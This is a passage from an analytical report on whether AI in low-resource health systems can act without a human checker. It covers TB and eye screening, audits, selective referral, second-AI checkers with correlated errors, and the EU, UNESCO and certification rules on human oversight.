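Some programmes may prefer to keep the radiologist for this reason, which is reasonable where radiologists are available. Freundeskreis Für Internationale Tuberkulosehilfe's *Evaluation of CAD-based triage for CXR interpretation during TB screening*, the registration of a trial at 80 screening events in Viet Nam, suggests that software which supports radiologists may be more acceptable than software which replaces them. Cost is also a weak argument for replacing them. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*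 describes a Philippine analysis in which screening cost 43,376 pesos per year of healthy life gained with AI and 47,667 with human readers, a saving of only 9%. The case for using AI without a reader is much stronger where nobody would otherwise read the X-ray.

### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. In screening, a nurse photographs the retina, and an autonomous system decides whether the patient should see a specialist. An early field study in Thailand found that poor images and slow internet disrupted the use of such a system. Researchers have since run trials of autonomous systems in Bangladesh and Rwanda.

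Unreadable photographs can matter more than the software's accuracy. In a hypothetical clinic, 100 of 1,000 patients need a specialist, and the software catches 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of the rest. If every photograph is readable, it refers 180 patients. If 20% are unreadable and the clinic refers all those patients to be safe, the total rises to 344, more than half of them because of an unreadable photograph. If the clinic instead sent those 200 patients home, about 20 who needed a specialist would leave without any assessment. Better lighting and a second attempt at the photograph could help this clinic more than a better model.

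Eye screening also depends more on scarce experts than TB screening does. A laboratory technician can run a sputum test, but a patient with a suspicious retina usually needs an eye specialist to confirm the damage and treat it. The software can save the specialist from examining healthy eyes, but where no specialist is within reach, it can only tell patients that they may be going blind. Poor internet access is an easier problem to solve. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* notes that TB software can run on a local computer without the internet, and a clinic with a poor connection should probably insist on the same for eye software.

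### When it is defensible to drop individual review

These programmes suggest five conditions for letting AI act without a review of each case. The table compares how well three uses can meet them.

| Condition | TB X-rays | Diabetic eye photographs | Language model advising on any complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded task | One disease, one type of image | One disease, one type of image | Any disease, described in free text |
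| A confirmatory test | Sputum test | Specialist's examination | Varies, and often nobody does one |
| Local validation | Compare scores with laboratory results | Compare decisions with specialists' readings | Needs enough cases of each condition |
| Monitoring for drift | Track referrals and laboratory results | Track referrals and unreadable photographs | Experts have to rate written records |
| A route for unreadable cases | Sputum test without an X-ray | New photograph or specialist | The model may answer anyway |

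The confirmatory test protects only the people the software flags. If the software wrongly clears someone, the programme has to rely on the likelihood that the case will be found later. Staff in Tondo argued that a person with TB would develop lasting symptoms and come back. The South African results give this some support, since at the threshold of 5 the software caught all 44 people who were probably infectious. But Phillips and colleagues put the death rate of untreated TB at close to 50%, so when the programme clears people, it has to tell them to return if they start coughing. The argument would fail for an emergency such as a heart attack, because a patient the software wrongly clears may die before the mistake is found.

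Local validation takes experts and laboratory work, but only once for each version of the software. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2025) tested CAD4TB on 1,012 X-rays from Thai people. Validation is a good use of scarce radiologists, because a few weeks of their work can inform the screening of many thousands of people. Scott and colleagues calculated that a smaller validation, with 138 people who have TB and 138 who don't, would be enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. But where 1% of people have TB, a programme would have to screen about 13,800 people to find the 138, so a country without stored X-rays and laboratory results would need help from elsewhere.

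Drift is a change in performance after the validation, for example because the programme moves to a different population, replaces its X-ray machine or updates the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) recommends that programmes record the software's version and verify its performance again after every substantial update. An update can change who gets a test even if the threshold stays the same. A programme can detect this by keeping a few hundred old X-rays and running them through both versions. If the new version gives lower scores to the same images, the old threshold will miss more people. Slower changes in the population are harder to detect, because the programme has laboratory results mainly for the people it flags.

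The Ugandan programme bypassed the software for people it could not X-ray. It offered 1,374 pregnant women a sputum test without an X-ray. This alternative needs enough capacity, or staff will be tempted to accept bad images to keep the queue moving. The sputum test also needs an alternative, since about 10% of the people whom the Ugandan staff asked for a sample did not provide one.

Even if a programme meets all five conditions, removing the human reader could lead to a missed diagnosis of cancer or heart disease in a city hospital with radiologists on duty, but very little would be lost on a truck in a district that has no radiologist.

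### Language models

A general-purpose language model that advises patients on any complaint meets few of these conditions, and validation is the hardest to meet. Suppose a ministry tests a model on 1,000 consultations spread evenly over 100 diseases. Even if the model gets all ten cases of a disease right, its true error rate for that disease could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The model could also be 95% accurate overall while missing nearly every case of one disease.

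Monitoring a language model also takes up physicians' time. A TB programme can compare its software's scores with laboratory results within days, but physicians have to rate a language model's advice case by case, as they did at Penda. A language model also has no obvious equivalent of an unreadable X-ray, and it may give confident advice even when the notes leave out something important. Developers can train a model to ask for more information or decline to answer, but a ministry would have to test whether it does so in the right cases.

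Narrower uses come closer to justifying decisions without a human reader. A model could ask people in their own language about coughs, fevers and weight loss, and send anyone with symptoms for a sputum test. It could renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets if a recent reading fell within set limits, and a state could certify it for that task alone. But the narrower the task, the more likely a fixed questionnaire or a simple rule would do it equally well and be easier to validate. A model would be worth using only if it could interpret what patients say when a form confuses them.

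There is little evidence on autonomous use in primary care. Pillay describes the chatbot that directed people in Mpumalanga during the pandemic but gives no figures on how often its advice was right or what happened to those who followed it. CataractBot in Bangalore sent answers before anyone had checked them, but it covered only one operation, and hospital staff reviewed most of the answers later.

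The Kenyan trial is stronger evidence about the quality of a model's advice, and most of the advice in the software's red alerts was sound. But the trial does not show that the software should act alone, because its advice was based on notes written by officers who had questioned and examined the patients. Without the officers, the software would have had to get this information from the patients directly, and the trial did not test whether it could.

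## Ways to share a few checkers among many sites

TB software can work without a reader for each X-ray, but a language model that advises on any health complaint still needs people to check it. A country with few specialists can have them check cases from many clinics at a central hub (remote review). It can also set the software to send them only the cases where its confidence is low (selective referral), ask them to check a random share of outputs (a sample audit), or have a second AI check the first. These arrangements save different amounts of specialist time and miss different errors.

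### Remote review

A clinic worker takes an image or writes up the case and sends it to the hub with the AI's output. A coordinator assigns it to a specialist, who accepts or corrects the output, and the clinic worker acts on the reply.

Pooling checkers shortens queues even if their number stays the same. Suppose five clinics each have one checker, who takes 3 minutes per case and receives 16 cases an hour. Under the queueing formula used earlier, a case waits 12 minutes on average. If the same five people share one queue at a hub, the average wait falls below 2 minutes, because no checker sits idle while cases pile up for a colleague.

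Real hubs are much slower. In the services described here, specialists read the cases themselves instead of checking an AI, but AI outputs would reach them the same way. *Evaluation of Current and Former Teleradiology Systems in Africa* cites a study of several countries in which the mean response time for X-rays was 6.1 hours. *Effectiveness of a Cloud-Based Telepathology System in China* reports a median of 16.9 hours for 23,167 tissue samples, and the median fell from 29 hours in 2016 to under 10 in 2019. In Uganda, specialists in Kampala read heart scans from the town of Gulu. They spent about 30 minutes on each case, but the median turnaround was 7 days, according to *Establishment of a cardiac telehealth program to support cardiovascular diagnosis and care*.

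The internet connection probably explains little of that week. Gulu uploaded each day's scans overnight in one to six hours, and if the network failed, the upload later resumed where it had stopped. A hardware fault in Kampala did far more damage, stopping the service there for five weeks. Unlike the loss of a single clinic's checker, a hub's failure affects every clinic that depends on it.

A clinic therefore needs a rule for what to do when the hub doesn't reply. A patient with a long-standing heart murmur can wait a week for a reply. For a feverish infant, the clinical officer might wait half an hour, then either treat the child as she would have without the software or send the child to hospital.

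A hub also needs people whose job is to answer. *Teleradiology Usage and User Satisfaction with the Telemedicine System* reports that Médecins Sans Frontières had to send out 661 queries to get answers on 554 cases, partly because the first radiologist could not always reply within 24 hours. Turnaround improved once the coordinators knew who was available. *CataractBot* (2024) describes a pilot at the eye hospital in Bangalore in which experts received the software's answers on their personal WhatsApp accounts and missed some among their other messages. Patients with urgent questions turned to Google while they waited.

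Kenya's PROMPTS service, a text-message helpdesk for pregnant women and new mothers, is much faster. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* reports that its software answers about 86% of messages automatically and passes the rest to trained staff. They work around the clock and reply to high-priority cases within a minute. The service also works without the internet, which matters because more than half of its users had basic phones in 2020, according to *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*.

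A fast reply is of little use to a woman who is bleeding and cannot reach a hospital. In one Kenyan county, the organisation behind PROMPTS linked the service to an ambulance dispatcher. The organisation reported in *Proceedings of the 2023 International Maternal Newborn Health Conference* (2024) that 1,371 women were connected to care in ten months. Other kinds of remote review also need local help, such as a radiographer to take the X-rays and somebody who can treat the patient.

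Remote review may be best as a stopgap while a country trains specialists. *Decreasing Histology Turnaround Time Through Stepwise Innovation and Capacity Building in Rwanda* found that the median wait for a tissue result at a Rwandan cancer centre was 30 days when the centre sent samples abroad, 14 days when remote experts read photographs of them, and 5 days with an expert on site. The centre used these arrangements one after another, so other improvements at the laboratory may explain part of the difference.

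Remote specialists also spend much of their time on cases in which their opinion doesn't change the treatment. In a study from Malawi, teleradiology changed treatment in 23.5% of cases. If software could identify those cases in advance, the same specialists could serve about four times as many clinics.

### Selective referral

In selective referral, the software gives each output a confidence score. Outputs that score above a threshold take effect immediately, and the rest go to a specialist. The country needs only enough specialists to review the referred cases, but it also needs an expert to set the threshold and check that outputs with higher scores are more often correct.

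A system is calibrated if its outputs are right about as often as its confidence scores indicate, for example 95% of the time when the score is 95%. Suppose that a site uses 510 of its software's 600 daily outputs unchecked because their scores are at least 98%, and sends the other 90 to a checker. If the software is calibrated, no more than about 10 of the 510 unchecked outputs should be wrong. If it is right only 90% of the time on those cases, 51 are wrong.

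Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone choose which outputs to refer to a checker. For example, software that is right 95% of the time might report 95% confidence in every output. Even a very informative score misses errors in which the software reports high confidence. Software that has learned an outdated dose from thousands of old documents will probably report as much confidence in that dose as in a correct one.

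CataractBot's records allow a rough estimate of how much work experts would save, and how many errors they would miss, by checking only the questions to which the software replied "I don't know". The hospital asked its experts to check all 1,797 answers, and they rejected 319. From the figures that Sachdeva and colleagues report, the experts would have had only about 240 answers to check (13% of the total), but would have missed about 174 of the 319 they rejected (55%).

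This is still much better than chance, since checking a random 13% of answers would have missed about 87% of the rejected ones. The missed answers were also less dangerous than you might expect from the figure. About two-thirds of the experts' corrections to medical answers added information, and only about 8% corrected a fact. But patients would have received the confident factual errors without any warning.

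Selective referral can also fail because too few checkers answer the referred questions. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for 20 community health workers in Rajasthan, India. The chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions and sent them to 15 nurse-midwives. It passed on an answer only if at least three nurse-midwives agreed, but each question received an average of 2.28 replies, and only 19 reached agreement. Those answers took about 59 hours on average, and the health workers had usually found the information elsewhere by then. Individual nurse-midwives took about 31 hours to reply, so dropping the rule would have produced many more answers, but they would still have been slow.

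Telling people that the software is unsure may itself affect their decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in the United States to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The table covers only the diagnoses that the researchers chose for the software to withhold. The software had got nearly all of these wrong.

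| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI "defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving more unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed ones than they had without AI. Everyone in the last group had confirmed that the message expressed no opinion, but some may still have read it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The software may also have drawn their attention to the diagnoses it did show.

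In that experiment, the referral went to the clinician who was already treating the patient. A clinic with one officer and no hub can only send referrals to that officer, so her training should cover what the message means. A remote specialist could instead assess the whole case before seeing any of the AI's predictions.

A service can also refer cases for reasons other than low confidence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes triggers such as a rare or severe condition, an unsupported citation, or answers that change when the software runs again on the same case. Such rules can catch some errors that the software makes with high confidence. They would still miss a high-confidence error that the software repeats each time it runs, if the patient seemed to have an ordinary complaint. Only a check of unflagged cases could find that error.

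### Sample audits

The random sample must come from everything the software produced, including outputs that nobody flagged. Before experts judge it, managers decide what result would make them restrict or stop the system. If a share e of all outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one error is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of cases contain an error, an auditor who checks a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only 80% of them, she needs a sample of 74 for the same chance.

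The formula also gives an upper bound on the error rate when an audit finds no errors. For an audit of 300 outputs, the 95% upper bound is about 1%, found by solving (1 − e)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for e. If the true error rate were higher, an audit of that size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. The 3 ÷ n rule applied earlier to the Kenyan trial is a shortcut for the same calculation.

One error in a sample of 59 does not show that a system is bad, because a system that is wrong only 1% of the time would produce at least one error in 45% of such samples. Estimating the error rate takes more cases, and 15 errors in 300 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 8%. Rare harms require even larger samples. For a serious harm that occurs in about 1% of cases, Amoei and colleagues suggest having experts review about 1,000 cases, which would contain ten examples on average.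 They call this a minimum for detecting the problem and say that measuring it precisely would take more.

The number of cases an audit must sample hardly depends on how many outputs the system produces, which makes audits attractive to a large network with few specialists. At 3 minutes each, a sample of 300 cases takes 15 hours to check, whether the network has 20 clinics or 2,000. Difficult diagnoses may take ten minutes or more each to judge thoroughly, which would raise the total to at least 50 hours.

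An overall error rate can hide a bad site. If 19 clinics have an error rate of 2% and another clinic of the same size has 20%, perhaps because its notes are poor, the overall rate is only 2.9%. If auditors checked 15 cases from each clinic, they would expect to find about three errors at the bad one and fewer than one at each of the others, which would be enough to justify a closer look.

An audit does very little for current patients. The hypothetical network produces 18,000 outputs in a 30-day month, and if 5% are wrong, 900 patients receive a wrong one. An audit of 300 outputs would include about 15 of those, and the experts might read them too late to help. Later patients benefit if managers act on the result.

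Audits need no specialist on site, but the clinic must have a clinician who makes the decisions in the meantime and writes notes that an auditor can judge. Someone also has to find out what happened to at least some of the patients, because otherwise the auditors can only compare one opinion with another.

### A second AI as the checker

A second AI can read every output within seconds and at little cost. It receives the case and the first AI's output and either passes the output or sends a warning to a person. Whether this helps depends on how often the two systems miss the same errors. If each system misses a share m of errors and their misses have a correlation of r, then:

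share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will together miss 12%, and if the correlation is 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

Recent studies consistently find that language models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. At the average correlation, if two checkers each miss 20% of errors, about 10% of errors would get past both.

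Adding more models helps little, because k models with an average correlation of r carry only as much information as k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r] independent ones. By that formula, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could exceed the equivalent of 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports somewhat lower average correlations, between 0.13 and 0.28 in different groups of models, but its ten models were still equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones.

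A legal advice office could face the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On the paper's questions, an office would have got 84.3% right by taking a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% right by using the best single model.

Using better models may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Buyers can reduce the overlap by choosing models whose writing is less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how similar the models' writing was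 by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together. Shared errors beyond those expected by chance were about half as common among the least similar pairs as among the most similar.

These studies mostly used examination questions and language exercises, so they do not give the correlation for a clinic's cases. Measuring it locally takes a large audit. In an invented example by Amoei and colleagues, a clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and an AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but an audit of 1,000 cases finds 1.5%. The proposed test rejects any pair whose shared errors could plausibly be more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. A pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. A small health service would probably be unable to show that errors are independent,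 so it should assume they are correlated.

A person may be a more independent checker than another AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. They also cite a small analysis suggesting that an AI is less independent after seeing someone else's answer. The AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A second AI should probably reach its own answer before it sees the first one's.

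The most direct evidence on automated checking in health comes from *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026). Ghafouri planted 416 errors, such as wrong doses and skipped laboratory checks, in records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system, then had six language models look for them. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty work from correct work and wrongly flagged 56% of the correct cases. With the agent's actions and the patient data, one of the two best models caught 85% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct cases.

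Different kinds of checker caught different errors. The table compares the errors caught by a majority of the six models with those caught by a simple rule-based program.

| Planted error | Caught by most of the models | Caught by the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 95% | 100% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 35% | 70% |
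| All errors | 87% | 71% |

Together they caught 97%, so a cheap set of fixed rules may add more than another language model. But we can learn little about false alarms from this figure, because Ghafouri chose as correct cases only those that had already passed the fixed rules. The one model with medical training missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the others caught all nine, so medical training did not guarantee a better checker.

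As with a human checker, false alarms become a bigger problem as the first AI improves. If 5% of outputs were wrong, 63% of the warnings from Ghafouri's best model would be real, but only 25% would be if 1% were wrong. A clinical officer who found three in four warnings mistaken might soon ignore them all.

The test involved no patients, and each faulty case had one planted error. The traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues involved real physicians but also relied on planted errors. Another approach is to give the second AI evidence the first lacked. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a checker that looks up a hospital's past messages before judging a drafted reply. This could help the checker account for local customs and drug supplies.

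### Comparing and combining them

The table applies each arrangement to the invented network, which produces 600 outputs a day, 5% of them wrong. Each case that reaches a specialist takes 3 minutes of their time. In this example, the second AI performs as well as the one that caught 85% of planted errors.

| | Specialist time per day | Delay for the patient | Errors it catches best | Staff still needed on site |
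|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote review of every case | 1,800 minutes | Minutes to weeks | Errors visible in the notes or image | Someone to prepare the case and treat the patient |
| Selective referral of 15% | 270 minutes | Only for referred cases | Errors the software is unsure of | A clinician who can manage while waiting |
| Audit of 10 cases a day | 30 minutes | None | Frequent or systematic errors | A clinician who keeps good records |
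| Second AI | About 130 minutes, for its warnings | Seconds, plus a wait after a warning | Errors the first AI does not share | A clinician who can act on a warning |

A sample audit works well with any of the other methods. Selective referral and a second AI both need one, because otherwise nobody would learn which errors they let through. Remote review and selective referral also work well together, as in PROMPTS, where software selects which messages the central staff read. Two AI checkers are the weakest combination unless they use different evidence or one applies fixed rules.

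Suppose the network sends a hub every case that either the software's confidence score or the second AI flags. If the confidence score catches 60% of the errors and the two checkers' misses correlate at 0.39, about 4 of the 30 daily errors get past both. The hub receives at most about 115 flagged cases a day. Adding 10 audited cases brings the work to a little over six hours. Two physicians could handle that at 80% utilisation, whereas checking every case would take seven physicians.

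The two physicians would also do better than the seven. If a physician recognises 60% of the errors she sees and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct outputs, checking all 600 cases leaves about 23 wrong decisions a day. Checking only the flagged cases leaves about 16, because the physicians see far fewer correct outputs that they could wrongly reject. But if the flags made them so suspicious that they wrongly rejected more than about 10% of the correct outputs they saw, checking everything would be better, provided that the network could find the other five physicians.

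## Who is responsible when the law requires a checker and none is available

A health service could choose the arrangement that leaves the fewest errors and still break a rule that requires a qualified person to approve every output. If it met the rule only formally, by having a clinical officer sign off, that officer might be held responsible for mistakes that only a specialist could have caught. How likely either outcome is depends on what the main laws and guidelines require and who must comply with them.

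### What the main texts require

The European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's site, divides responsibility for high-risk systems between suppliers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

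Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so monitoring could be enough for some systems. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, which roughly doubles the checking work. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. European lawmakers evidently accept that a checking rule can require more work than its benefits justify, although they based the exemption on how authorities use the system, not on staff shortages.

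Article 26 has no exemption for a deployer that cannot find a competent overseer, so the most natural reading is that such a deployer is not allowed to use the system. But the article lets the deployer organise its own resources and does not require the overseer to be on site, so a specialist at a remote hub could qualify. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

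The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old system for years without the AI Act requiring it to assign a competent overseer.

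The same regulation relaxed a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Lawmakers made the change partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller organisations. They kept the requirement for competent overseers, which is unchanged in Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

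The AI Act applies directly in EU member states, so it does not generally govern a clinic in Nairobi that treats Kenyan patients. It may still affect the software the clinic uses. A company that sells in both the EU and Kenya would probably include the same override button and warning about automation bias in both markets, but only the European buyer would have to provide a trained person to use them.

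UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) covers many more countries, but member states apply it voluntarily. Its general rule is that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". Under it, governments should ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The passages on oversight and health do not specify how skilled these humans must be, so an officer who approved whatever appeared on her screen would satisfy the wording. They also do not cover what a clinic should do if it has no competent person. However, UNESCO counts public oversight as a form of human oversight and encourages governments to consider certifying AI systems, which leaves room for other arrangements.

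Toro-Tobon writes that WHO, the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. That is stricter than the wording of Article 14, and stricter than WHO's own recommendation on TB, which lets programmes use software in place of a human reader. Since untreated TB is often fatal, clearing a patient could count as a life-and-death decision. WHO's TB recommendation would then conflict with UNESCO's general rule, unless TB screening is an exception. WHO's recommendations bind clinics only if a national government adopts them.

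Some software falls outside the rules for medical devices. Toro-Tobon notes that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency patients, and that language models in primary care are often general-purpose products. Both are often unregulated, so the kind of AI a clinical officer is most likely to consult may be the least regulated.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is a directive that binds only the department itself. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that it does not apply to the CIA or to law enforcement. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use. The department must also establish training for each system, and the controls must be easy for trained operators to understand.

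The directive's policy section makes no exception for units without trained operators. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get input from the operator. Breaking off is a sensible default for a weapon because a missile fired at the wrong target cannot be recalled. But in a clinic, switching off the AI also harms patients if the officer's unaided decisions are worse.

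The directive also excludes unarmed aircraft and systems that are not weapons. It would not have covered the ScanEagle surveillance drones, even if American crews had flown them, and it probably does not cover software that only ranks targets, as Maven did before the Minab strike. Its training requirements therefore may not apply to the analysts whose mistakes determine what a weapon hits.

### Letting the state do the checking

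Two legal scholars in South Africa proposed a solution to this problem in 2024, starting from the right to health, which requires care to be both safe and accessible. Their literature review found that a medical expert should check a medical AI's outputs. But in places such as rural Nigeria, where an app detects birth asphyxia (a dangerous lack of oxygen in newborns), people use AI because no experts are available. Requiring an expert checker for safety would take away their access to this care.

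On one reading, the human right to benefit from scientific progress obliges governments to remove rules that deny people useful technology without good reason, to ensure that the technology is safe and to provide a remedy if it causes harm. It follows from this reading that the state should regulate AI products and certify them before clinics use them. Public institutions would then carry out human oversight instead of the doctor at the bedside.

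The first half of this argument is strong, because requiring a specialist cannot protect patients where none is available. The second half is weaker because, in the scholars' own review, human checkers do more than find errors. They also adapt advice to the patient's values, explain it and take responsibility for the decision. A certificate can limit errors and perhaps make it clearer who is responsible, but the regulator cannot ask each patient which side effects she would rather live with. Many of these clinics also have a clinical officer or nurse. The argument justifies dropping the requirement for an expert but not for a person.

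The scholars contrast European rules, which aim mainly to limit the risks of medical AI, with Chinese policy, which promotes its use partly to bring care to rural areas. China offers some precedent for their approach because it shows that a government can choose different priorities, but it doesn't show that rural patients are safer as a result.

### Whether regulators have the capacity

Certification moves the shortage of experts from the clinic to the regulator, which needs far fewer of them. Suppose that assessing a product takes 60 days of expert work and reviewing an update takes 15. A country with 20 products, each updated twice a year, would need 1,200 days for the first assessments and 600 days a year for the updates. If an expert works 220 days a year, the first assessments would take one expert about five and a half years, and the updates would then occupy nearly three experts full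 time. By comparison, the hypothetical network of 20 clinics needed 12 physicians on its payroll just to check its own consultations.

Even three suitable experts may be hard to find, because they need to understand medicine, statistics and software. The AI developers who complained that their regulators lacked technical knowledge may have exaggerated, but wealthy countries have struggled too. The European Union said it postponed its own rules because technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that oversee and assess AI products. A poorer country that relied on certification could easily have certificates before it had anyone able to judge the products.

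A regulator who approves AI outputs without thinking would be worse than a clinical officer who does so, because the regulator endangers patients at every clinic in the country and the officer endangers only her own. Each clinic might also check less carefully because the product had a certificate.

Sharing assessments between countries is a promising answer. If all 54 African countries separately assessed the same 20 products, the first assessments would take about 295 years of expert time, compared with five and a half if each product were assessed only once. With shared assessments, the number of capable regulators would matter less than whether other countries could trust their results. WHO already does something similar for TB software, so governments can choose among the products that met WHO's standards without repeating the whole evaluation.

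But a shared assessment cannot replace all local testing. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, a summary of work by the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays. It did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital instead of signs of the disease. A certificate based on the first hospital's results would have misled every other hospital. TB software also needs different thresholds in different places, so each country would still have to check a shared assessment against its own patients.

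Certification carries a further risk when the government is also the buyer. Telangana defended its welfare algorithm partly because it was saving the state money. A health ministry that had just paid for an AI adviser might be equally reluctant to find fault with it. The certifier should be independent of the ministry, although in a small country the same few experts may advise both.

### A lower standard for poorer patients

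Replacing the expert with a certificate could create two standards of care. A patient in a rich city would get the AI and a specialist, while a poor patient would get the AI and a clinical officer. This would be unfair if the government could easily provide the specialist. But for the poor patient, the most important comparison is with the care she would otherwise receive.

Suppose an officer makes the wrong decision in 30% of cases on her own and 20% with AI, while a specialist with AI is wrong in 10%. A rule that requires a specialist leaves the poor patient with a 30% chance of a wrong decision and the city patient with a 10% chance. Dropping the rule lowers the poor patient's chance to 20%, which halves the gap between them, even though the law then treats them differently.

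That argument depends on the 20% figure. Records were better in the Kenyan trial, but the trial did not establish that fewer patients were harmed, so a government should not assume that AI improves care wherever specialists are absent. If the true figure were 35%, an exemption for poor areas would harm the people with the fewest alternatives. Companies might also use these areas to test products not ready for patients elsewhere. A fair exemption would require evidence from similar clinics that the AI does better than their existing care.

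An exemption could also do harm by reducing the pressure to hire specialists. Using the same figures, suppose a government would provide specialists after ten years under the strict rule, but only after twenty under the exemption. Under the strict rule, the error rate would be 30% for the first ten years and 10% for the next ten, an average of 20%. Under the exemption it would be 20% for all twenty years, so the delay would cancel the exemption's whole benefit.

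A ban on AI is unlikely to make a poor government train specialists that quickly, so the exemption probably does more good than this example suggests. But the exemption should expire unless the government renews it, and the government should have to show that the shortage is real. Otherwise a ministry could create a shortage by freezing recruitment and then use it to justify doing without checkers.

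### Price's case against relying on clinicians

The United States has far more doctors, but Price argues that most clinicians there also lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, according to The Regulatory Review's summary. The FDA sets national standards but still expects clinicians to review the basis for each recommendation and use their own judgement. Hospitals are supposed to test systems locally, but many smaller ones lack the support staff and pass that work to their clinicians too. This leaves the treating doctor to catch any mistakes that the regulator and the hospital missed.

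Doctors cannot detect some of those mistakes by treating individual patients. A doctor whose hospital had bought the pneumonia algorithm might notice a few odd results, but she would need hundreds of cases to see that it had learned the wrong thing. Bias is also hard to detect this way. Price notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. A clinician cannot easily allow for a weakness in the data if the developer has not told her what it contained.

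For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and continued support. In the longer term, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to evaluate whether AI works with minimal oversight in places with little medical expertise. Experts would then audit random samples of its outputs.

This improves on certification alone because the test resembles the conditions of use. If specialists corrected an AI's worst mistakes during its trial, the results would be weak evidence of its safety in a clinic without specialists. But Price's proposal depends on a strong regulator, and the FDA is much better staffed than most. It would also take an enormous number of tests to show that each kind of advice from a general-purpose language model was safe without oversight. His short-term proposal is therefore more useful for most poor clinics.

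### Why keep somebody in the clinic

The best argument for an individual checker is partly that she knows things the developer and regulator do not. An officer in Nairobi knows which blood oxygen levels are normal at that altitude, which drugs are in stock and which abbreviations her colleagues use. She can see that a patient is pregnant even if the notes do not mention it. A central assessment could include a few of these details, but it could not keep up with changes such as a pharmacy running out of a drug.

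Many patients also need a person's help to give consent. Two treatments may suit the same illness, one with worse side effects and the other too expensive for the family to continue. An AI might rank them according to its designer's idea of a good outcome. An officer can explain the choice in the patient's own language and find out what matters to him. But if she has never prescribed the drug, she may not understand it well enough to do much more than read the screen aloud, and the patient should know that.

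Finally, a named person can answer for the decision. The patient can ask her for her reasons and demand that she reconsider. Without her, he might have to complain to a ministry in the capital or a company abroad. But having someone to contact is not enough if that person can't or won't change the outcome, as the families who took their evidence to officials in Telangana found.

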